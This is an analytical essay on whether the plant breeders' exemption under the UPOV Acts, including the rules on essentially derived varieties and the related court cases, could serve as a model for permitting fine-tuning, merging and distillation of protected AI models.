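# The plant breeders' exemption as a model for building on protected AI models: fine-tuning, distillation and the limits of permitted use

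## Plant varieties, AI models and the question of building on protected work

The breeders' exemption in plant variety law lets anyone use a protected variety to breed others without its owner's consent, and usually to sell the new varieties. AI developers also make new models from existing ones, but no jurisdiction has a breeders' exemption for them. Could a legislature write one, and which ways of building on a model would it cover?

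Suppose a wheat breeder buys a rival's protected seed, crosses the plants with a line of her own, and keeps the best offspring over several generations until she has a new wheat that breeds true. She needs no permission to do this, and she can usually sell the new wheat in competition with her rival's. But she needs her rival's consent to sell it if it counts as essentially derived from the rival's variety (roughly, a distinct variety that keeps the essentials of the old one), or if producing it requires using the rival's variety each time. A patent on the plant or on one of its traits would be a separate matter.

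Suppose a developer pays for access to a rival's AI model, asks it a few hundred thousand questions and trains a new model on the answers. No statute gives the developer the freedom that a breeder has. The developer's rights depend mostly on the terms accepted when opening the account, and providers of commercial models commonly forbid customers to use the service to build competing models. If the rival had published the model for download, the licence would set the terms instead, and licences vary a good deal.

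The AI company does not own more than the seed company does. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at Sidley Austin, says that the European Union has no special intellectual property right in AI systems and that owners protect the core of a model mainly through trade secrets and contracts. The breeder therefore faces a formal right with an exemption written into it, while the developer faces a looser set of restrictions with no exemption for making new models.

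### What a breeder's right covers

A species such as bread wheat contains many varieties. UPOV describes a variety as a narrower group that people have selected from within a species and whose plants share a defined set of characteristics. Farmers choose between varieties for traits such as yield or disease resistance.

UPOV (in full, the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants) is a treaty organisation based in Geneva. Its 1961 convention, revised in 1978 and 1991, sets the common rules for breeders' rights, which national and regional offices grant. The system is still growing, and UPOV (2026) reports 80 members covering 99 states, about 33,850 applications in 2025 (nearly 62% of them in China) and 209,840 titles in force.

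A breeder has to apply for the right, and the variety has to pass an examination. It must be new, distinct, uniform and stable, and it needs a suitable name. A variety counts as new unless the breeder has already been selling it for longer than a short grace period. For distinctness, examiners look at characteristics that the plant physically expresses, such as its height or time of flowering. A DNA profile can support the application but cannot be the basis for it. Uniformity and stability are required because, if the plants differed too much from one another or changed from one generation to the next, nobody could tell which plants the right covered.

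The right gives the breeder control over propagating material, meaning the seed, cuttings, tubers or other parts from which new plants grow. Under the 1991 treaty text, reproduced in IPPT's *Article 14*, others need the breeder's consent to produce or reproduce the material, condition it for propagation, offer it for sale, sell, export or import it, or stock it for any of those purposes. Under certain conditions the control extends to the harvest. The right lasts for a fixed term, which Seed World gives as at least 20 or 25 years, depending on the species. In the United Kingdom, according to Bird & Bird's *Plant Breeders' Rights*, the term is 25 years for most varieties and 30 for trees, vines and potatoes.

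This list shows why breeders need an exemption. To cross her rival's wheat, the breeder in the first case may well have to grow and multiply it, and multiplication is the first act on the list. Without the exemption, she would be infringing long before she had anything to sell. Her finished wheat is different because, as Seed World explains, the right protects a variety as a whole, as the expression of its entire genome. A cross takes about half its genes from each parent, but the owner of one parent has a right in that parent variety and no separate claim on the half that went into the offspring.

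### What an AI model consists of

Most of the value of an AI model lies in its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. These start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds in text or images, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. According to a California Assembly paper, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) and was trained on about 25,000 chips for nearly 100 days, at a cost of some $63 million. GPT-4 is old now, but training a model still costs vastly more than copying the finished model, which the paper says can fit on a thumb drive.

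Companies release their models in two main ways. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run or alter them on their own machines, usually under a licence that sets conditions and may rule out particular uses. With a closed model, the owner keeps the weights private and sells access through an interface, where customers send questions and receive answers.

Several techniques can turn an existing model into a follow-on model, which here means any model developed with the help of an earlier one.

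Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights and changes them, typically on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats fine-tuning as one more step in the chain of processing that produced the original model, and no sharp technical line separates a long fine-tune from a continuation of the first training run.

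An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains to work alongside a model's original weights, changing the model's behaviour without altering those weights. Adapters take little computing power to train and are easy to share, but they do nothing without the model they were made for.

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model. The simplest version averages the weights number by number. Merging generally requires models with the same internal structure, and it works best when they were derived from the same original model. It may need no new training.

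In distillation, a developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to imitate them. This does not require a copy of the teacher's weights, so the owner of a closed model cannot prevent it just by keeping the weights secret.

Real models often mix these techniques. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) uses Vicuna, a chatbot that academic researchers released in 2023, to illustrate the tension between reuse and ownership. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their exchanges with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Vicuna therefore builds on both Meta's weights and ChatGPT's outputs, and a rule that covered only one of these would leave Vicuna's position partly unsettled.

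### Why the comparison is worth testing

Breeders and AI developers have the same trouble recovering their costs. UPOV estimates that a successful variety takes 10 to 15 years to develop for many species, and notes that others can often reproduce it easily once it is on the market. In a 1930 report quoted in ILN IP Insider's *Seedlings of Ideas for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a US Senate committee observed that once a new variety leaves its breeder's hands, it "may be reproduced in unlimited quantity by all." Anyone can likewise make unlimited copies of a model's weights once they are published.

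A right with no exceptions could hold back breeding, because breeders use one another's varieties as raw material. A new wheat usually comes from existing wheats, many of them somebody else's, and a breeder who needed consent for each cross would have to ask competitors, who would have every reason to refuse or to charge heavily. UPOV, which administers the system, defends the exemption on the ground that access to protected varieties sustains the greatest progress in breeding. This is UPOV's view and not a measurement, but the reasoning is hard to fault where each product is the starting point for the next.

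AI developers are in this double position too. NovelAI, a company that offers AI-generated text and images, built its image models by modifying the architecture and training process of Stable Diffusion, a model that others had released. As *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* recounts, NovelAI later reported a breach involving its own proprietary software and source code. A company like that has an interest in strong protection for what it has made and an equally real interest in weak protection for what it started from. (Taking source code in a breach is, of course, nothing like breeding from seed bought in a shop, and no one would extend the exemption to it.)

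The plant rules are a useful model because they separate the two interests, leaving breeding free and placing the limits on selling. In *The Future of IP in the Regulation of NGTs* (2026), Jocelyn Bosse, a lecturer in intellectual property law at Queen's University Belfast, describes a "full" exemption that covers both breeding and the sale of the new variety. She adds that it has been less full since the 1991 revision, which introduced essentially derived varieties. Some legislators still value the freedom to breed highly. The European Parliament relied on the exemption's breadth when it proposed, unsuccessfully, to ban patents on plants made with new genomic techniques (gene editing and related methods) and leave plant variety rights as their only protection.

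There are also reasons to doubt that the rule would work well for AI models. The most basic is that buyers of wheat seed receive the whole variety, and so have everything they need to breed from it, while subscribers to a closed model receive only some of its answers. A statute that permitted subscribers to fine-tune the model would be of little use to them, since they do not have its weights.

The two fields also differ in how much work it takes to turn the old product into a new one. A breeder's cross reshuffles two genomes and is followed by years of selection, whereas a developer can finish a small fine-tuning job within hours and keep nearly everything that was valuable in the original model. When an improvement takes so little work, it is much harder to tell a genuine improver from the free rider the Senate committee had in mind. Plant law addresses a version of this problem through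 the rule on essentially derived varieties, but that rule has not been heavily tested, since disputes over plant breeders' rights very rarely end up in court, according to Bird & Bird.

Another difficulty is that the breeders' exemption limits a right that an office has examined and registered, whereas nobody registers model weights. Even copyright in weights is doubtful. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) raises the concern that they lack a human author, and McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that they fall outside the rules on derivative works because they are functional rather than expressive. A legislature would therefore have to decide whether to loosen contracts and trade secrets or to create a new right together with its exception. Creating a new right could leave developers with less freedom than they have now.

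### Comparisons already in print

Several writers have come close to this comparison. ILN IP Insider treats the US Plant Patent Act of 1930 as a precedent for AI. It argues that Congress stopped trying to fit plants into the existing idea of an invention and asked how to reward the people who bred them, and that it should now do the same for works that people make with generative AI. This is an argument for a new right in what a model produces, and it does not address whether others could build on the model itself.

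Iana Kazeeva's 2024 book on special-purpose intellectual property regimes compares EU and US protection of databases, designs and plant varieties, then turns in its last chapter to AI-generated works (University of Vienna, *New Book by Iana Kazeeva*, 2024). That chapter, *Sui Generis Intellectual Property Protection for Works Generated by AI Systems* (Kazeeva, 2024), finds that the best rationale for exclusive rights in this field is to protect investment in developing AI systems. The breeder's right has much the same rationale. If a legislature accepted it for models, it would soon have to decide what competitors could do with a protected model. However, Kazeeva goes on to assess protection for the works that AI systems generate, not for the models themselves.

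Bosse (2026) also compares plant variety rights with copyright, asking in the title of *Plant variety rights and copyright* whether it is "time to embrace the comparison". She considers it too simple to contrast "weak" plant variety rights with "strong" patents, as the debate over gene-edited plants usually does. The comparison with copyright is attractive for AI models because copyright already protects software code. However, copyright starts from the opposite default to plant variety rights. A writer generally needs consent to adapt a protected novel into a play, while a breeder can create a new wheat from a protected one without consent and at most needs it to sell the result.

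We found no published proposal for a breeders' exemption covering AI models, so the comparison here is our own. We use the invented term "essentially derived model" as the counterpart of an essentially derived variety. It means a follow-on model that is distinct from the original but predominantly derived from it, and that keeps its essential characteristics. No law defines the term, and it is far from obvious what the "essential characteristics" of a set of weights would be.

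## What the breeders' exemption permits under the 1978 and 1991 Acts

Anyone modelling an AI exemption on the plant breeders' exemption would have to start from the treaty wording, which is only a few lines long. There are two versions, and both still bind governments. APBREBES's *UPOV War against Farmers* (2024), a campaign group's attack on the system, counts 17 UPOV members under the 1978 Act and 62 under the 1991 Act. New members can join only under the 1991 Act. Nigeria has joined since that count, according to AIPH's *Report of the UPOV 2025 meeting week* (2026).

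Both Acts let breeders use protected varieties without consent. They differ over which of the resulting varieties a breeder can then sell freely.

### The 1978 wording

The breeder's right in the 1978 Act is fairly narrow. Under Article 5(1) of UPOV's *International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants* (1978), others need the owner's consent to produce propagating material for commercial marketing, offer it for sale or market it. Article 5(3) deals with breeding in two sentences.

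The exemption in the 1978 Act first permits the use of a protected variety "as an initial source of variation for the purpose of creating other varieties". A breeder crosses two plants, or finds a mutant, and keeps the offspring that differ from the parents in a useful way. The exemption does not cover someone who multiplies the protected variety and sells it under a new name, because that person has not created another variety. But the required difference could be small. Under Article 6, one important characteristic could be enough to distinguish a new variety from the known ones, whether the initial variation was natural or artificial. A mutant with a new flower colour might well have qualified.

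The same sentence also permits "the marketing of such varieties", which gives the exemption its commercial value. The breeder can sell her new variety in competition with the old one and owe its owner nothing. The exemption carries no duty to ensure payment, whereas Article 9 requires a government that restricts the right in the public interest, to spread a variety widely, to ensure that the owner receives "equitable remuneration".

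The second sentence limits the exemption by requiring the breeder to get consent when repeated use of the protected variety is "necessary for the commercial production of another variety". This repeated-use rule is hard to understand without some knowledge of how companies produce hybrid seed.

### Hybrid seed and the repeated-use rule

Maize is the usual example. A seed company keeps inbred lines, which it has self-pollinated for generations until the plants within each line are almost identical. When it crosses two well-chosen lines, the first generation is uniform and usually much more vigorous than either parent. If a farmer sows grain from that hybrid crop, the next crop is uneven and generally yields less, because the genes have reshuffled. The company therefore cannot multiply the hybrid from its own seed and has to cross the two parent lines again for every batch.

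Once a breeder has a new wheat that breeds true, she could lose every seed of the protected parent and still supply the market indefinitely. The producer of a hybrid, by contrast, has to keep multiplying the parent line on a commercial scale.

Without the repeated-use rule, a competitor could buy one bag of a protected line's seed, multiply it, and use it as a hybrid parent for as long as the hybrid sold. The owner's right would then be worth very little, since the line may have little value except as a parent. The 1978 Act's list of restricted acts might not have covered this use, because it applied to producing and selling the line's own propagating material, and the competitor would sell only the hybrid.

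The rule applies to production, so a breeder may use the protected line as often as she likes while developing a new variety. It also requires the new variety to depend on the protected one. The United Kingdom's version of the rule, in section 7 of the *Plant Varieties Act 1997*, applies to a variety only if "its nature is such that" nobody can repeatedly produce it without repeatedly using the protected one. (Essentially derived varieties come under a separate limb of the same section.) A hybrid's producer therefore needs consent even if the hybrid looks and performs nothing like its protected parent line.

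The 1991 Act keeps the rule on repeated use but moves it to Article 14(5)(a)(iii). In the text that IPPT reproduces, this provision extends the owner's right to "varieties whose production requires the repeated use of the protected variety". The Act drops the word "commercial", although a separate exception for private, non-commercial acts probably leaves the practical result much the same. The owner's right now also covers exporting, importing and stocking the hybrid's seed.

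### Three exceptions in the 1991 Act

In 1991 the delegates widened the breeder's right, so that others now need consent to produce or reproduce propagating material for any purpose. The draft before the conference would also have required consent for any other "use" of the material. UPOV's *Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1992), which prints the draft beside the final text, shows that the delegates dropped this requirement and left each country free to add further acts that need consent.

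A right this broad restricts gardeners and scientists as well as competitors, which is probably why the 1991 Act has exceptions that the 1978 Act did not. Article 15(1) excludes three kinds of act from the right, and every member must recognise all three.

One exception covers acts that are both private and non-commercial. UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Exceptions to the Breeder's Right* (2009) gives the examples of an amateur gardener who propagates a variety solely for his own garden, and a farmer whose whole crop feeds the household. A farmer who saves seed on his own land to grow a crop for sale may be acting privately, but he has a commercial purpose and may fall outside the exception. At the 1991 conference, the United States proposed narrowing the exception to exclude private acts that unreasonably conflicted with the owner's exercise of the right. The delegates rejected the proposal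 by twelve votes to five, with three abstentions, after Italy's delegate objected that it would be hard to tell reasonable from unreasonable in practice.

Another exception covers acts "done for experimental purposes". A university that plants a protected barley to measure its resistance to a fungus could rely on this, whether or not it intended to breed anything.

Article 15(1)(iii) of the 1991 Act contains the breeders' exemption. It covers "acts done for the purpose of breeding other varieties", whether or not they are private, non-commercial or experimental. In its notes, UPOV describes the exemption as a fundamental element of the system and says there are "no restrictions" on using protected varieties to breed new ones. The notes are non-binding guidance, but the treaty's text supports them.

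The 1991 Act lists breeding and experimental use as separate exceptions, although people sometimes describe it as having cut the breeders' exemption down to experimental use. That reading would make the second half of Article 15(1)(iii) almost pointless, because it
permits the production, sale, export and stocking of the new varieties, except those covered by Article 14(5), and breeders who could only experiment would not need that permission. The editors' notes in the conference records also match the breeding exception to Article 5(3) of the 1978 Act, but give no 1978 counterpart for the private and experimental exceptions.

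In reply to requests, UPOV (2004) issued a one-page clarification on 6 December 2004. It compares the two provisions and concludes that a breeder needs no consent to use a protected variety for breeding under either Act. Only the conditions for marketing the resulting variety differ. UPOV administers the treaty and has an interest in reassuring breeders, but the two texts support its conclusion.

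Under Article 14(5) of the 1991 Act, a breeder needs consent to sell a variety that depends on repeated use of the protected one, is not clearly distinguishable from it, or is essentially derived from it, meaning that it is distinct but keeps the protected variety's essential characteristics. The 1978 Act already contained the repeated-use rule, and a variety not clearly distinguishable from the protected one would hardly have counted as an "other" variety under that Act. The rule on essentially derived varieties was new. It ended the freedom that Canada's delegate, Bradnock, described to the conference, under which whoever produced such a variety owned it wholly and could exploit it without any control by the first breeder.

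Article 14(4) of the 1991 Act lets a country require the breeder's consent for additional acts, but only "subject to Articles 15 and 16", so it cannot use this power to restrict the breeders' exemption.

### An example under both Acts

Suppose a breeder buys seed of a protected maize line, A, and crosses it with an unprotected line, B. She self-pollinates the offspring and selects the best plants for several years to produce a new line, C, which she sells to seed companies. In its notes, UPOV uses the same A, B and C to illustrate the exemption.

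Under the 1978 Act, the breeder needs no consent at any stage, because Article 5(3) lets her use A as an initial source of variation to create another variety, C, and then market C. Under the 1991 Act, she needs the exemption sooner, because growing extra plants of A for her crosses already counts as reproduction. Article 15(1)(iii) permits this, even though she intended to profit from the start. She can also sell C unless it falls under Article 14(5), which it usually will not after an ordinary cross and several years of selection among varied offspring.

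Suppose instead that she had repeatedly crossed the offspring back to A until she had A's genome with a single useful gene from B. Breeders call this backcrossing, and the 1991 Act mentions it as one way to obtain an essentially derived variety. She could do the work without consent from A's owner, but would probably need it to sell the result. In a country under the 1978 Act, she could sell it without consent as long as the new gene gave it an important characteristic that clearly set it apart.

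Let C again be the variety produced by the ordinary cross. The breeder can apply for her own right in C, and the owner of A can then breed from C on the same terms. This reciprocity partly explains why companies that own many varieties tolerate the exemption.

Some years later she finds that A crossed with C gives an excellent hybrid, D. Under either Act she may make the cross and test it without consent, but she needs consent to produce D for the market, because every batch of D's seed must be produced using A as a parent. She needs that consent however long she worked on C and however much D differs from A.

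She could take a licence from A's owner, wait for the right in A to expire, or breed a new line to replace A as the parent. For a crop like maize, the right must last at least 15 years from grant under the 1978 Act and at least 20 under the 1991 Act. She may use A as starting material for the new line, but under the 1991 Act she would still need a licence from A's owner if the new line were essentially derived from A.

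### The US research exemption

Congress put the exemption into a single sentence in the Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970, now 7 U.S.C. 2544. According to govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, using and reproducing a protected variety "for plant breeding or other bona fide research" does not infringe. The official heading is "Research exemption", but the exemption is not limited to scientists, since Congress expressly named plant breeding and attached no condition about profit.

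Section 2544, the research exemption, does not address selling the new variety. For that, a breeder has to check the separate list of infringing acts, which begins in OpenJurist's *7 USC 2541* with selling or marketing the protected variety. Congress lengthened that list in 1994 but left the research exemption as enacted in 1970.

Section 2544 recently came up in litigation between two seed technology companies. Corteva sued Inari in Delaware in 2023 over one patent, and later added four more patents and hundreds of plant variety certificates. In May 2026 the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department filed a statement that supported Inari on using patented inventions for incremental innovation but did not address the certificates. ip fray's *DOJ-ATR filed statement in seed patent case without antitrust claim* (2026) attributes the omission to section 2544, and interprets the statement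 as an attempt to extend the same policy to patent law, which has no equally broad exemption for breeders. That explanation is plausible, but the omission does not settle how a court would apply section 2544 to the certificates.

### Saving seed on the farm

The breeders' exemption does not cover a farmer who saves part of the harvest of a protected wheat variety to sow next year, because the farmer reproduces the same variety and makes no new one. Article 15(2) of the 1991 Act covers this practice separately and lets each country decide whether to allow it. The farmer must sow the seed on his own holding, and the country must keep the permission within reasonable limits and safeguard the breeder's legitimate interests. UPOV's notes suggest that a country might let small farmers pay less than large ones, or nothing.

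The delegates to the 1991 conference argued at length about letting farmers save seed from their harvest to replant. Kiewiet, for the Netherlands, pointed out that farmers are the main buyers of seed and called permission to save it a major loophole. He wanted to limit the practice to crops such as cereals, peas and potatoes, where it was already customary, and to make farmers pay for it. Other delegations sympathised, but none seconded his text. The conference recommended against extending the practice to kinds of farming where it was not already common.

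US law also keeps the two freedoms apart. Under section 2543 a farmer may save seed from his own crop and plant it on his own farm. Farmers who mainly grew crops for purposes other than seed could also sell saved seed to one another for planting until Congress removed that permission in 1994. The treatment of small farmers is still disputed within UPOV, where a working group has proposed a seminar for October 2026 and Norway has complained about the lack of progress on revising the 2009 notes.

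### Why the drafters left breeding free

Neither Act states a reason for the exemption. The 1978 preamble says only that the public interest may require limits on breeders' rights in general.

In February 1957 the French government invited twelve states to the first conference, in Paris, and enclosed a list of questions, printed in UPOV's *Actes des Conférences internationales pour la protection des obtentions végétales* (1974). The seventh asked whether protection should prevent other breeders from using a variety as starting material without a licence, or whether they should remain free to do so, "comme ils le sont actuellement" (as they are at present). Breeders were therefore already using one another's varieties, and a licence requirement would have been new. The invitation also reported that the breeders' association, ASSINSEL, wanted a convention that would confirm established trade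 practices. This argument from existing practice carries some weight, because the people asking for the new right would themselves have to work under the exemption, but it is not evidence that free breeding produces better varieties.

At the 1991 conference, Denmark accepted that the owner of an initial variety deserved a share in varieties essentially derived from it, but feared that a claim lasting the whole term of protection would block new varieties. It proposed ending the need for the owner's consent ten years after the grant of the right in the initial variety. Hoinkes, for the United States, asked what would happen to a breeder whose variety had failed to sell for twelve years before someone else succeeded with a derived one. Bradnock replied to Denmark that advances in biotechnology had left conventional breeders worried that others could take over their varieties very easily, and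 that the time limit would remove half the benefit of the new rule. The conference rejected the Danish proposal by fourteen votes to two, with three abstentions. Only the cross-references in the breeding exception changed between the draft and the final treaty.

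## Essentially derived varieties: what may be bred but not freely sold

Before the 1991 conference, governments and breeders largely agreed that the owner of an initial variety should have a claim on varieties essentially derived from it. They spent much less time on what "essentially derived" meant. The delegates put a definition in Article 14(5)(b), and legislatures, courts and UPOV itself have interpreted it differently since.

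### Why the delegates added the rule

The old rules let a competitor take a successful variety, change something minor and sell the result as his own. Examiners tested for distinctness using characteristics that generally had little to do with what made a variety worth growing. Joël Guiard, then chairman of UPOV's Technical Committee, said at UPOV's *Seminar on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2013) that the minimum distance between protected varieties was shrinking in some species. Examiners, he said, had begun using statistical tests to separate varieties whose differences were not necessarily visible.

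In *Nador Cott Protection SAS v Asda Stores Limited & Anor* (2026), an English High Court case about mandarins, lawyers for the supermarket chain Asda gave the example of a breeder who spends heavily on developing a crisp, juicy apple. A second breeder then induces a mutation that puts a tiny spot at the base of each leaf. The spot doesn't matter to buyers, but it makes the tree distinct, so the second breeder can obtain a separate right and compete with the first.

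Flower breeders worried most about mutants, since anyone who noticed a branch with flowers of a new colour could propagate it. Some maize breeders made equally small changes by repeated backcrossing. From the early 1980s, genetic engineering let a company do this faster by inserting one gene into a rival's variety and leaving the rest of the genome in place. If the company had patented the gene, it could stop the original breeder from using the improved variety, but the breeder had no claim against the company.

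The drafters considered requiring the initial owner's consent to sell the new variety, or giving the owner only a right to "equitable remuneration". A compromise would have required consent in general, but only payment if the new variety was a substantial improvement. The final treaty requires consent in every case, so the initial owner can refuse.

Some participants would have preferred to make distinctness harder to achieve by counting only "important characteristics". The idea failed because a characteristic's importance depends on how people use the variety and can change over time. The delegates' own definition has much the same problem, since it depends on "essential characteristics", which UPOV now accepts may also change.

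### The test in Article 14(5)

A variety is essentially derived only if it meets requirements of derivation, distinctness and conformity.

To meet the derivation requirement, the variety must be "predominantly derived" from the initial variety, or from another variety that is itself predominantly derived from it, "while retaining the expression of the essential characteristics" that result from the initial variety's genes. In its *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2023), UPOV interprets "predominantly" to mean that the new variety keeps almost all of the initial variety's genome, and more than normal crossing would leave. A variety can therefore have only one initial variety. Close resemblance is not enough, because two offspring of the same cross may be nearly alike without either being derived from the other.

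Any new variety must meet the distinctness requirement to qualify for its own right. The leaf spot would satisfy this requirement. A variety that did not meet it would fall under the separate rule on varieties not clearly distinguishable from the protected one.

Under the conformity requirement, the variety must match the initial variety in its essential characteristics, "except for the differences which result from the act of derivation". UPOV says essential characteristics are fundamental to the variety as a whole and should contribute to its principal features, performance or value. Asda's lawyers suggested that petal colour is probably essential to an ornamental rose but not to a carrot. The requirement compares the traits that plants display. An earlier draft compared their genotypes, but the delegates changed it because nobody had a clear method of assessing conformity across a whole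 genome.

Article 14(5)(c) gives examples of how breeders may obtain essentially derived varieties, including selecting a mutant, backcrossing and genetic engineering. The delegates declined to define essential derivation by breeding method, so a mutant does not automatically qualify.

The derivation and conformity requirements are hard to reconcile. Suppose a red rose produces a white mutant, and colour is an essential characteristic of that rose. The white rose has not retained the red colour, so it seems to fail the derivation requirement. But it passes the conformity requirement, because the treaty excuses differences caused by the derivation, which here is the mutation.

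A broad reading applies that excuse to both requirements, so the owner of the red rose controls sales of the white one. A narrow reading gives "retaining" its ordinary meaning, so the white rose can be sold without the owner's permission. Legislatures have tried to avoid the problem in opposite ways. The EU's regulation omits the words about retaining essential characteristics and requires only that the derived variety conform "essentially" to the initial one. Australia's statute excludes any derived variety with a distinguishing feature that is important rather than cosmetic.

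### Whose consent the seller needs

Suppose A is a protected initial variety and another breeder develops B, which is essentially derived from it. She can breed B freely. She can also obtain her own right in B, because the office does not consider essential derivation when deciding whether to grant one. But she needs consent from A's owner to sell B.

If the breeder of B has protected it, A's owner also needs her consent to sell B, and anyone else needs consent from both of them. This gives her bargaining power, although A's owner can keep selling A while they negotiate. A's owner loses the claim over B when the right in A ends, and has no such claim in a country where nobody protected A.

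If a third breeder derives C from B, and C also meets the test in relation to A, he needs consent from A's owner to sell C but not from B's, even though he worked directly from B. Article 14(5)(a)(i) extends an owner's right only "where the protected variety is not itself an essentially derived variety".

Guiard explained that the drafters wanted to avoid a cascade of dependency. Without this limit, the seller of the tenth variety in a line might need consent from all nine earlier owners. With it, the tenth variety's breeder needs consent only from the owner of the initial variety, and anyone else selling it needs at most one more, from the tenth variety's owner. The limit disadvantages improvers like B's breeder, who may have to pay A's owner but can collect nothing from breeders who build on her improvement. In *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived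 Varieties?*, Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek (2020) defend this allocation, arguing that the extended right exists to reward people who cross plants and select from the offspring, which can take up to 20 years, and not those who derive varieties from that work.

Under this limit, a breeder facing a claim from the owner of an earlier variety can also try to show that the earlier variety was itself essentially derived, in which case its owner has no claim on varieties derived from it.

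### UPOV's changing guidance

The conference asked UPOV to begin work on guidelines immediately. A 1992 draft stated that the need to retain essential characteristics limited the number of differences, but the conformity requirement did not. Based on the treaty's examples, the draft concluded that the differences caused by derivation should be "one or very few". UPOV's committees shelved the draft in 1993, and its Council adopted no explanatory notes on the subject until 2009.

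The law firm Cooley compares the later versions in *UPOV Releases Explanatory Notes Further Defining Protection for Essentially Derived Varieties*. In the 2017 notes, UPOV repeated that an essentially derived variety should have only one or very few differences from the initial variety and must retain its essential characteristics. A breeder who had changed an essential characteristic, or made more than a few changes, therefore had a good argument for selling her variety without consent.

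UPOV weakened both arguments in October 2023. Under its current notes, varieties with a single parent, such as those produced by mutation, genetic modification or genome editing, are always considered predominantly derived. (A fine-tuned model has a single parent in much the same sense.) The conformity requirement also sets no upper limit on the number of differences, which may include differences in essential characteristics. For varieties with two or more parents, predominant derivation still depends on how much of one parent's genome the breeder has kept, for example through repeated backcrossing.

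Under the 2017 notes, a company that edited five traits of a rival's wheat could have cited the number of changes to argue that its variety was not essentially derived. That number does not help under the 2023 notes, and the company cannot dispute predominant derivation either. It can still argue that its wheat has not retained the original's essential characteristics, because UPOV repeats that requirement in the new notes without explaining how it fits with the rest.

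These notes, like UPOV's others, are not binding. Cooley points out that even the treaty takes effect in the United States only through legislation. The definition Congress enacted in 1994 still includes the words about retaining essential characteristics.

### How courts have applied the test

In most countries, the owner of the initial variety has to bring a claim in court. The EU's plant variety office grants rights but has no mandate to decide whether a variety is essentially derived, according to Seed World. Courts have issued few rulings, and those rulings conflict on what the owner must show.

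The Dutch Freesia case of 2008 was easy to decide. DNA tests found no difference between Van Zanten's variety Ricastor and Hofland's Mercurius, and the two matched in 38 of the 39 listed characteristics. The exception was Mercurius's slightly rougher stem. The judge ordered Hofland to stop selling Mercurius.

The flower breeder Danziger's cases over Million Stars, its successful variety of Gypsophila, were harder. Florists use the plant's tiny white flowers in bouquets. Danziger sought an injunction in The Hague against Bambino, a variety from Biological Industries. In September 2007 the judge granted one provisionally, partly because of what IE-Forum's *Danziger Dan Flower Farm vs. Biological Industries Plant Propagation Ltd. c.s* (2007) describes as a high genetic resemblance between the two varieties.

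Biological Industries denied using Million Stars and claimed that Bambino differed from it in at least nine relevant characteristics. The judge did not believe the denial and gave the differences little weight (Overdijk, 2013, *Essentially Derived Varieties*). Overdijk was counsel in all three of the Dutch cases described here. The parties settled in 2010 before the appeal was decided, so the ruling carries limited authority.

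Danziger did worse in an older dispute over Blancanieves, a Gypsophila owned by the Dutch company Astée Flowers. Danziger had been warning growers that Blancanieves was essentially derived from Million Stars, and by 2002 Astée had gone to court to stop the warnings. Official tests had found that the varieties differed in 17 of 21 characteristics. Danziger replied that all or most of these differences arose because the breeder had multiplied the plant's chromosome sets, and so resulted from the act of derivation.

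In December 2009 the Hague Court of Appeal ruled for Astée. It relied on the 1992 draft to hold that an essentially derived variety could differ in only one or a few heritable characteristics. Nine of the 17 differences concerned the plant's architecture and the form of its flowers, the features that matter in a cut flower, and the court held that nine was too many. The Dutch legislature had omitted the words about retaining essential characteristics from its statute as an unnecessary duplication, so a narrow reading does not depend on those words alone.

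Danziger also sued over Blancanieves in Tel Aviv, where the statute places more of the burden on the defendant. According to Gabrieli's *Presentation on Court Decision on Essentially Derived Varieties in Israel* (2013), if the owner proves genetic conformity, or shows that the later variety keeps the essential characteristics apart from minor differences, the defendant must prove that the variety is not essentially derived. The Tel Aviv court treated the resemblance as circumstantial evidence that the defendant had bred from the original, and required the defendant to explain the "suspicious conformity". The court in The Hague, by contrast, found the visible differences between the same two varieties enough to reject Danziger's claim. Israeli law also allows a compulsory licence, with payment, if the owner of the initial variety prevents the breeder of a derived variety from using it.

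The English mandarin case tested the treaty's wording most directly, because the United Kingdom had copied it closely. Nadorcott mandarins are seedless only if pollen from other citrus varieties doesn't reach them, so growers cover the trees with nets or plant them far from other orchards. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, irradiated Nadorcott budwood and produced Tang Gold, which is nearly sterile and is seedless wherever it grows. Nadorcott's owner sued Asda for selling the fruit. Both sides accepted that the varieties differed only in seediness and pollen viability, and that the irradiation had caused both differences.

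In March 2026 Mr Justice Mellor decided that Tang Gold was not essentially derived from Nadorcott because it had not retained Nadorcott's essential characteristics. It was predominantly derived from Nadorcott and clearly distinguishable from it, and it met the conformity requirement once he set aside the effects of the irradiation. But he reasoned that seediness and pollen viability were essential characteristics because they affected where growers could plant the trees and what it cost to manage them. The conformity requirement excuses differences caused by derivation, and he refused to read the same excuse into the word "retaining".

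The makers of Tang Gold escaped the owner's claim by removing the seeds, which are a drawback in a mandarin. The judge accepted that derivation could add new essential characteristics, provided the old ones remained. A breeder who adds a trait is therefore more likely to need consent than one who alters an existing trait. This distinction will be hard to draw, because a gene that gives wheat resistance to a disease also removes its susceptibility.

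The Hague court's approach would probably have favoured Nadorcott's owner, since two differences easily count as "one or very few". Mellor said that the EU's wording might produce a different result. A Spanish court has had a case about the same two varieties since 2008 but had not set a trial date when he ruled. The Grocer reported the week after the judgment that Nadorcott's owner had announced an appeal in England.

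Australia's plant variety registrar decides such claims in the first instance and has required little of defendants. In 2005 the owner of Sir Walter, a popular lawn grass, claimed that a rival called B12 was essentially derived from it. The distance between the joints on B12's stems averaged 50.4 millimetres, against 57.1 for Sir Walter. The registrar accepted evidence that shorter gaps help turf withstand wear, found the difference important and dismissed the claim. This approach makes outcomes easier to predict, but it gives initial owners little protection against rivals whose varieties have a small but useful difference.

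### Whether the 2023 notes shrink the exemption

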